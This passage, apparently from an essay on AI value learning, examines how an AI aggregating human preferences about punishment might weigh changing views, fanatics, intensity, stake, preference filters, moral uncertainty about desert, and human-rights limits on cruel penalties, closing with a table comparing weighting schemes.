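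An AI that treated today's preferences as fixed could therefore keep enforcing penalties that people would later reject. But updating them is also risky, because an AI that set penalties for decades would help create the preferences it measured. If it stopped imprisoning burglars, or started flogging them, and people got used to the change, later surveys might seem to show that the change was right.

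Arbital addresses this problem by counting a change in someone's values as progress only if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A change that came from noticing that murders had not increased after abolition would count, but one that came from merely getting used to the law would not. A survey that recorded only the new opinion would not show which of these had caused the change.

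### When a changed answer is a change of mind

People also change their answers for no apparent reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many violent crimes each patient had committed. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

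Some of this was probably noise, but many participants' choices changed in a more orderly way, relying on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, and an AI should follow the change only in the second case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell which explanation is right from records of choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

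Noise makes individual changes in the punishment studies hard to interpret. In Manchester, 42% of participants changed their answer about the death penalty, although the average hardly moved. Many of them may have wavered between neighbouring points on the scale. But random wavering would not move the answers to 12 questions in the same direction, so the overall shift away from prison is better evidence of a real change. That shift could also have come from a shared wish to give the answers the organisers seemed to want.

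In Norway, participants who had chosen unusually harsh or mild sentences tended to move towards the middle after discussion. Olaussen suggests that they adjusted when they discovered how unusual their choices were. But extreme answers are often partly due to chance, so some of these people would probably have answered more moderately the second time even without the discussion. Researchers could check this by asking a control group to answer twice without a film or discussion.

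If a woman chooses prison for a burglar on Monday and community service on Thursday, an AI could show her both answers and ask which she stands by. If she says she learned after Monday how often prisoners reoffend, and she still chooses community service a month later, she has probably changed her mind. If she was tired on Thursday, Monday's answer is the better guide. If she doesn't know why she changed her answer, the AI should treat her as undecided instead of automatically using her latest answer.

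The same test has to apply to people who become harsher. A designer who accepted every move towards mercy as reflection but dismissed every move towards severity as noise would be assuming from the start that reflection makes people less punitive.

### Whether fanatics would change their minds

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics might still endorse their values after idealisation, the process of imagining people as better informed and more thoughtful. The essay describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, regard doubt as evil and want to lock in their values before anyone can change them. Learning more would not necessarily change the views of someone who rejects any evidence against their doctrine.

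Arbital gives a more hopeful account of ordinary hostility. In its example, someone wants to outlaw green shoes and believes that his motives are kind. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would notice his bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change his mind. Facts might change a fanatic's mind too, but Cederborg argued that they would do so only if the fanatic's wish to punish rests on a factual belief.

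The disagreement depends largely on what idealisation does to a fanatic's certainty. He may not change at all if it gives him facts but leaves him certain that no argument can count against his doctrine. Making him open-minded first may make him merciful, but only by removing the trait that made him a fanatic. Supporters of CEV can reply that considering arguments fairly is part of thinking better, and that an AI has little reason to act on a wish someone keeps only by refusing to listen to objections. This is reasonable, but it is a moral judgment about which kinds of thinking should count, and the fanatic doesn't share it.

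The essay describes many followers of fanatical movements as ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and predicts that many fanatics could eventually reform. So part of the disagreement is about how many would not reform.

No existing experiment can answer that. The people who went to Manchester had agreed to spend a weekend listening to their opponents, which a fanatic would probably refuse to do. The Nordic participants judged robbers and drug smugglers, not people they regarded as enemies of everything they held sacred. Both studies mainly reported averages, which can fall even if a small group doesn't change its views. Even on whether more offenders should go to prison, where the Manchester average fell by half a point, 35% of participants gave the same answer before and after.

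A more relevant experiment would recruit people who consistently say that evil people should suffer forever, and give them facts, opposing arguments and months to think. If nearly all of them changed their minds and still held the new view a year later, the hope behind CEV would look much stronger. But if some didn't change their minds, CEV's supporters could say those people needed more time or better arguments, and no experiment could run long enough to rule that out.

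## Which weighting schemes can be defended

No experiment can show what everyone would want after unlimited reflection, so designers who want an AI to act on people's views about wrongdoers have to decide how much weight to give the views people hold now. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, borrows a useful division of that task into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers must settle all three before the AI can consult anyone, so they can't leave these choices to the AI.

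### Five tests

A weighting scheme for punishment should do reasonably well on five tests.

- Equal respect: nobody has less say because other people look down on them.
- Resistance to extreme answers: a few people can't move the penalty far by wanting, or pretending to want, something very harsh or very lenient.
- Protection of those punished: offenders and suspects are safe from cruel or undeserved penalties, however popular these are.
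- Respect for differences: societies that deal with wrongdoers in different ways can go on doing so.
- Feasibility: researchers have the necessary data or could collect it.

These tests are moral judgments too, and someone who believed only in majority rule would drop the third. The tests also conflict, because some penalties that societies would keep are cruel.

### Counting people or counting societies

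Population weighting counts every person equally, on the grounds that nobody should have to earn a say. But equal counting does little for people whom most others dislike. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of an intolerant majority who find even knowing that a small minority lives among them "very disagreeable". If everyone's feelings count equally, the total may favour removing the minority. Convicted offenders are often about as unpopular. Defenders of population weighting can fairly answer that democracies combine equal votes with rights that no vote can remove, but they then concede that equal weights alone don't protect offenders.

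Giving every society equal weight stops a few very large countries from setting penalties for everyone. It also gives some influence to small communities such as the Saramaka, whose ways of settling disputes would otherwise barely affect the result. But it treats individuals very unequally, because each Luxembourger would count as much as about 2,000 Chinese people. A country could also double its influence by splitting in two. National averages also hide the disagreement within each country, which is usually larger than the disagreement between countries.

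In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise for international assemblies: weight each country's vote by the square root of its population. China's vote would then have about 45 times the weight of Luxembourg's. Penrose reasoned that one person's vote is less likely to decide a national result in a larger country, and that these weights would give every citizen about the same chance of affecting the final outcome. The correction makes sense where each country casts a single vote, but an AI could count individuals directly and wouldn't need it.

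### Strength of feeling

Equal votes also don't reflect how much people care. Weighting by intensity would help the burglar in one respect, since he surely cares more about losing six years of his life than any onlooker cares about his sentence.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total satisfaction, against examples in which a hostile majority persecutes a few victims. He said that real persecutors' desires are never strong enough to outweigh the suffering they cause. Chang replies that the desires needn't be very strong if enough people have them. This makes Hare's defence especially weak for an AI that pools the preferences of eight billion people. Suppose a cruel sentence harms the offender 100 million times as much as it pleases any one person who wants it. If nobody else cared, the sentence would still increase total satisfaction as long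 as more than one person in 80 wanted it. Counting those wishes at a tenth of their strength would only raise the threshold to one person in eight. Chang would exclude such wishes completely, because under any discount a large enough crowd's wishes could still outweigh the offender's suffering.

Intensity is also hard to measure, and people who know that strong feelings count have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Giving everyone the same number of points to divide among many questions partly fixes this, because being angrier doesn't increase a person's total influence. But someone who cared only about punishing heretics could put every point toward that.

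### Who has most at stake

Weighting by stake gives more say to the people a decision affects, which explains why the burglar's neighbours should count for more than strangers on another continent. It is less helpful for comparing the burglar with the householder, because it lets one of them judge their own case. A man facing six years in prison outweighs a woman who has lost a television if stake means what someone could lose from the decision, but she outweighs him if it means the wrong someone has suffered.

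Designers could avoid much of this by weighting people by their stakes when setting the general rule, instead of when deciding the sentence in a particular case. Before any burglary happens, everyone living under the rule could become a victim, a defendant or a defendant's relative, although some are much more likely to than others. People in Johannesburg would then have more say than people in Switzerland over how Johannesburg treats burglars. The designers would still have to estimate each group's stake, which the international surveys on crime don't measure.

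### Whether offenders count

Household surveys usually leave out people in prison, and British law bars most convicted prisoners from voting. A designer who relied on ordinary polls or votes could therefore exclude many offenders without deciding to.

Moret asks what would happen if a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) drew only on the wishes of men, or only on those of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Everyone else's interests would matter only as far as the people included cared about them. Moret is concerned with animals and possible digital minds, but the argument also applies to prisoners, who have more reason than most people to fear what others want for them.

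A criminal conviction is a poor reason to exclude someone's views on punishment, though some people think offenders should lose their say along with their liberty. Stealing a television doesn't make a man wrong about what murderers deserve, and courts convict some innocent people. A majority that could exclude everyone it convicted could also exclude its opponents by making their activities a crime.

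Including prisoners would seldom change the result, though. Roughly 11 million people are in prison worldwide, about one in 700, so they would barely move a median. Equal respect requires counting them, but they are too few to protect themselves by voting and need some other protection.

### Knowledge and reflection

Demands for harsher sentences seem to deserve less weight when they rest on mistakes about current sentences, as many did in the Nordic study. The economist John Harsanyi took this view, as Chang explains. He thought only people's true preferences should count, meaning what they would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a clear state of mind. He distinguished these from their manifest preferences, which may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions.

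Giving well-informed people extra votes is a poor way to find true preferences. A test of knowledge about criminal justice would partly measure schooling, and people with little schooling are more likely to end up in prison. Whoever wrote the test would also decide which facts matter. It would be fairer to inform a random sample and then count their answers equally, as the Manchester poll did. This needs only a few hundred people in each country. However, few countries have held such a poll on crime, and the organisers still choose the briefing material.

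### Local rules for local cases

Local rules remove the need to find one sentence for the whole world. Johannesburg could send burglars to prison while Zurich gave them community service, with each city counting its own residents equally. Local rules can also allow for differences in circumstances. If Van Kesteren is right that people in poorer countries regard a heavy fine as worse than a short prison term, a common scale of penalties would rank the two wrongly for people in either poorer or richer countries.

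This arrangement leaves local minorities unprotected. Christians in Egypt are one example, because most supporters of sharia in Pew's survey there wanted it to apply to all citizens. Muslims in Pakistan who want to leave the religion are another. A right to move away would protect only people with money, papers and somewhere to go.

Some crimes also take place in more than one country. If a man in one country defrauds a pensioner in another over the internet, the designers have to decide which country's rule applies. Existing law on jurisdiction would often give them an answer, but it sometimes gives more than one.

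### Excluding some preferences before counting

Designers could exclude some preferences instead of adjusting how much each person counts. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) points out that a theory based only on satisfaction gives no way to distinguish a starving person's satisfaction at being fed from a sadist's satisfaction at hurting someone. He proposes input filters, which remove certain kinds of preference before anyone adds up the rest.

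Harsanyi's filter removes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that we give weight to other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt someone else out of spite. In his view, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing".

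The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would ignore all external preferences. In one example, a white applicant supports a law school's policy of excluding black students. His preference is personal if he supports the policy because it improves his own chances of admission, and external if he supports it out of contempt for black people. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is double counting, because it makes a person's prospects depend on how much others like or respect him as well as on what they need for themselves. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring these preferences is undercounting, because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them.

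Chang agrees with Hart that Dworkin assumed what he needed to prove when he called counting external preferences "double counting", but thinks these preferences should be excluded for another reason. Adding up preferences is attractive because it treats people as equals, and a preference for some people to matter less than others contradicts that. This is a good reason to exclude racist preferences but a weaker reason to exclude a preference for imprisoning burglars, because someone can want burglars imprisoned and still believe they matter as much as anyone else.

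The table shows how the two filters would treat some preferences about the burglar.

| Preference | Harsanyi | Dworkin |
|---|---|---|
| The householder wants nobody to burgle her again | Counts | Counts |
| The burglar's mother wants him to stay out of prison for his own sake | Counts | Excluded |
| A neighbour enjoys the thought of him suffering | Excluded as antisocial | Excluded |
| A stranger thinks burglars deserve a year in prison | Excluded as a moral preference | Excluded |

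Dworkin's filter excludes merciful preferences as well as cruel ones, and Harsanyi later accepted this broader exclusion. Chang also objects that Dworkin excludes people's moral preferences about their own lives. An environmentalist may enjoy recycling because she thinks it is right, and a planner who ignored that benefit would see her effort as a waste that should be discouraged. Chang would count such preferences. Under his version, an AI could give weight to a prison officer's wish not to take part in an execution, but not to her wish that the state should execute nobody.

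The economist Ng (1999) argues in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that we should count any happiness a person gets from seeing others do well. He would leave out pure concern for other people's welfare, because including it counts that welfare more than once. Designers who extended this to punishment would count the householder's relief when the burglar goes to prison. Unless they added another filter, they would also count the neighbour's enjoyment of the burglar's suffering, which Harsanyi wanted to exclude.

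Harsanyi's and Dworkin's filters would also prevent the AI from pursuing retribution, even though Carlsmith and colleagues found that Americans choose sentences mainly by desert. Without judgments of desert, the AI would consider people's safety, the householder's losses and the burglar's interest in his freedom. It could still pursue deterrence, incapacitation, rehabilitation and reparation. Cederborg's requirement would have much the same effect.

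### A judgment of desert or a taste for harm

A retributivist can object that the filters misrepresent her view. When she says that the burglar deserves a year in prison, she is making a moral claim, which could be true even if she took no pleasure in the thought of his imprisonment. Sigler (2018), in *Humility, Not Doubt*, describes how people support such claims by offering arguments and checking whether the claims fit their other convictions, such as those about fairness or treating wrongdoers as responsible for their choices.

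This is a strong reply to the filters, but it is also an argument against adding up judgments of desert. Sigler points out that the popularity of a moral belief doesn't make it true. An AI that finds most people think a burglar deserves five years has learned only what they believe. A designer could still treat their answers as evidence of what he deserves, assuming that many people are more likely to be right than one. Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem supports this if each person is right more often than not and they judge independently. But people who learned their views from the same parents, preachers and newspapers don't judge independently.

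A designer might try to keep sincere judgments of desert and remove malice by asking follow-up questions. Someone who thinks a burglar's punishment should fit the crime ought to be able to name a sentence that would be too harsh. Her answer should become more lenient if she learns that somebody forced the burglar to do it, and stay the same if the burglar is her brother. The designer could also ask whether sincere remorse would be enough. Daily Philosophy's *Retributivism and Uncertainty* notes that some retributivists think wrongdoers ultimately deserve to feel guilty, a view close to restorative justice.

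Economic games offer another check. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes altruistic punishment from spite, envy and malice, which researchers study with games that let players destroy one another's money. A player who pays to harm people who have done nothing wrong is probably not judging what those people deserve.

These checks would catch some people who simply like to hurt others, but they would work less well for people with mixed motives. A man might think that five years is the most a burglar deserves, accept every reasonable excuse, and still enjoy the thought of each year. Answers about motives are also unreliable, as Crockett's experiment with hidden punishments showed, and malicious people could learn which answers get past the filter. A filter could reduce the influence of malice, but offenders would still need other protection from cruel penalties.

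### How sure a punisher has to be

Believing that someone deserves to suffer is different from being sure enough to act on it. In *Punishment and Moral Risk*, Kolber (2018) argues that reasonable retributivists can't be sure enough. They have to believe that the offender committed the act, but also that people have free will, that suffering is an appropriate response to wrongdoing, that the state may impose it and that this sentence is proportionate. Kolber lists nine such propositions. If a retributivist is 95% confident of each, and they are independent, her confidence in all nine is

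0.95<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.63

Even 99% confidence in each proposition gives only 91% confidence overall. Scholars often interpret proof beyond reasonable doubt as requiring at least 90% or 95% certainty of guilt, because punishing an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. Kolber sees no obvious reason to accept more doubt about whether a guilty person deserves punishment. However, his figure of 63% overall confidence assumes the propositions are independent. If they tend to be true or false together, overall confidence could be as high as 95%.

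Sigler answers that people should hold moral claims with humility rather than attach percentages to them, since nobody can test or measure such claims. This doesn't fully meet the challenge, because people are surer of some moral claims than of others, and someone who is barely convinced that a man deserves to die has good reason not to kill him.

*What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require* (Atiq, 2018) gives a more detailed reply. Atiq interprets retributivism as forbidding people to punish someone they know to be undeserving. A judge who is 50% sure that a man deserves punishment doesn't know that he is undeserving. But if she punishes five such people in independent cases, there is a 97% chance that at least one didn't deserve it. Atiq compares this to a vaccine that prevents a debilitating disease but will certainly kill somebody in a large population.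 Giving the vaccine can be permissible because nobody knows who will die, but it would be wrong to give it to a particular person who was certain to die from it.

The comparison is weaker for punishment because people usually accept a vaccine for their own benefit. An AI that sentenced millions of people would almost certainly punish some who didn't deserve it. Atiq accepts that this counts against punishing, but he would weigh it against the value of preventing crime. He also calls existing criminal law extremely harsh and unjustifiable, so his argument offers little support for an AI that copied current sentences.

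Kolber argues that people who punish only to prevent harm are less exposed to this challenge, because failing to punish also carries risks. But Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, would also require strong justification for locking people up only to protect the public.

Doubt about proportionality is a reason to choose a sentence towards the lenient end of people's answers. Kolber cites figures from around 1999 showing that the average offender served five months in the Netherlands, 29 in the United States and 140 in Colombia. Different mixes of crimes may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that all three countries were punishing proportionately.

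An AI could choose the longest prison sentence that at least three-quarters of people consider no more than the offender deserves. In the invented example of a hundred answers, 40 people wanted no prison for the burglar, so this rule would not imprison him. Kolber acknowledges that retributivists who wanted to be very sure of not punishing too much might have to give rapists one month and murderers two, and that it is doubtful such short sentences would justify the cost of a criminal justice system.

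### Limits that no total can override

Designers could also forbid certain penalties no matter how many people want them, as international law already does. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) prohibit torture and "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment", and the Covenant doesn't let governments suspend this ban even in an emergency. The Convention against Torture (1984) adds that no exceptional circumstances can justify torture. All six countries in the survey on endless punishment have joined the Convention.

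The limits are less clear for penalties that some states still use. The Covenant allows countries that keep the death penalty to impose it for the most serious crimes. The Convention's definition of torture leaves out pain that results only from lawful punishment. United Nations human rights bodies consider flogging unlawful, but some governments that use it disagree.

Critics say such limits impose Western values on everyone else. When the Declaration was adopted in 1948, much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule, and Saudi Arabia was one of eight countries that abstained. Governments joined the treaties regardless of what their citizens thought, and most Pakistani Muslims in Pew's survey supported penalties such as amputation.

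This objection has some force against a ban on all corporal punishment. It is much weaker against a ban on endless pain, because only a minority in each of the six countries surveyed wanted that punishment. It also does not account for disagreement within a society. A Pakistani thief facing amputation may be one of the Muslims who oppose it, and leaving the decision to the majority would impose other people's values on him.

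A limit on what an AI may do would also interfere with societies less than the critics suggest. If an AI refused to flog anyone or help with flogging, Pakistan's courts could still order floggings. An AI would need a much stronger justification to stop the courts from flogging people.

Yudkowsky's objection to writing protections into CEV partly applies here too, because a short list of forbidden penalties gives programmers some power over the outcome. But the list leaves nearly every question about sentencing to other people.

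### Agreement instead of a total

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers shouldn't try to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. They propose that each AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed to. This would require many systems with different standards, and none would need to represent humanity's view of wrongdoing.

People who disagree about prison might still agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone take violent revenge on a flatmate. They might also agree that a bank must give a reason and allow an appeal when its software freezes a customer's account. They could agree on both without changing their minds about what burglars deserve.

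Agreement is harder to reach when the system's role includes choosing a penalty. If suspects can veto the rules, they may block any effective punishment, but if they can't, they depend on everyone else's goodwill. Negotiations also tend to favour people who can wait, and a suspect with a frozen account usually can't. The proposal suits systems with limited roles best and is less useful if one very powerful AI makes most of the decisions.

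Where designers still have to combine people's interests, they could use a rule whose results people consider a fair compromise. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares adding each group's benefits with multiplying them, as Nash's bargaining rule does. Suppose one health policy would save three equally large groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, while another would save each group $51. Adding favours the first policy by 203 to 153, but multiplying favours the second by 132,651 to 10,201, because one very small benefit makes the whole product small.

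The researchers showed American adults three policies at a time and asked which was the best compromise. When one policy had the highest Nash product and another had the highest sum, participants who saw only the numbers chose the policy with the highest Nash product in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and the one with the highest sum in 37 (17%). Participants who also saw a bar chart, which the researchers designed to make the sums visible, chose the policy with the highest Nash product more often, in 165 of 216 answers (76%), and the one with the highest sum in 26 (12%). Random choice would have given each policy about a third of the answers.

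Answers given without a chart were less reliable. When both rules favoured the same policy, only 42% of these answers selected it, compared with 73% among participants who saw the bar chart. The choice of rule may matter less often than these results suggest, since the two rules disagreed in only 0.7% of the cases that Moore and colleagues took from the Moral Machine.

All the policies in the experiment benefited everyone, whereas punishment deliberately makes someone worse off. The groups were also equal in size, and the Nash product gives larger groups more weight. Suppose a harsh rule is worth 10 to each of 99 people and 1 to a burglar, while a mild rule is worth 9 to each of the 99 and 100 to the burglar. The burglar's factor in the product is 100 times as large under the mild rule, but the other 99 people's combined factor is (10/9)<sup>99</sup>, or about 34,000, times as large under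 the harsh rule, so the Nash product selects the harsh rule. A lone offender would need more protection than the Nash product provides.

### How the schemes compare

No scheme does well on all five tests, but some make up for one another's weaknesses. In the most defensible combination, each society takes the median of its own members' answers, preferably after giving them accurate information, and the designers forbid a short list of cruel penalties everywhere. Counting everyone equally respects each person, the median limits the effect of extreme answers, and local decisions allow societies to differ. The list protects offenders from the worst penalties a local majority might want, but not from sentences that are merely too long. Where people can agree on standards for a particular AI system, those standards should take priority.

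The scores below are judgments based on these arguments, and they assume that the designers use a median wherever they can.

| Scheme | Equal respect | Resists extreme answers | Protects those punished | Respects differences | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Equal weight per society | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Weight by intensity | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
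| Weight by stake | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Extra votes for knowledge | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Equal votes after information | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Local rules | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Excluding external preferences | Disputed | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Forbidding cruel penalties | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Agreed standards for each role | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
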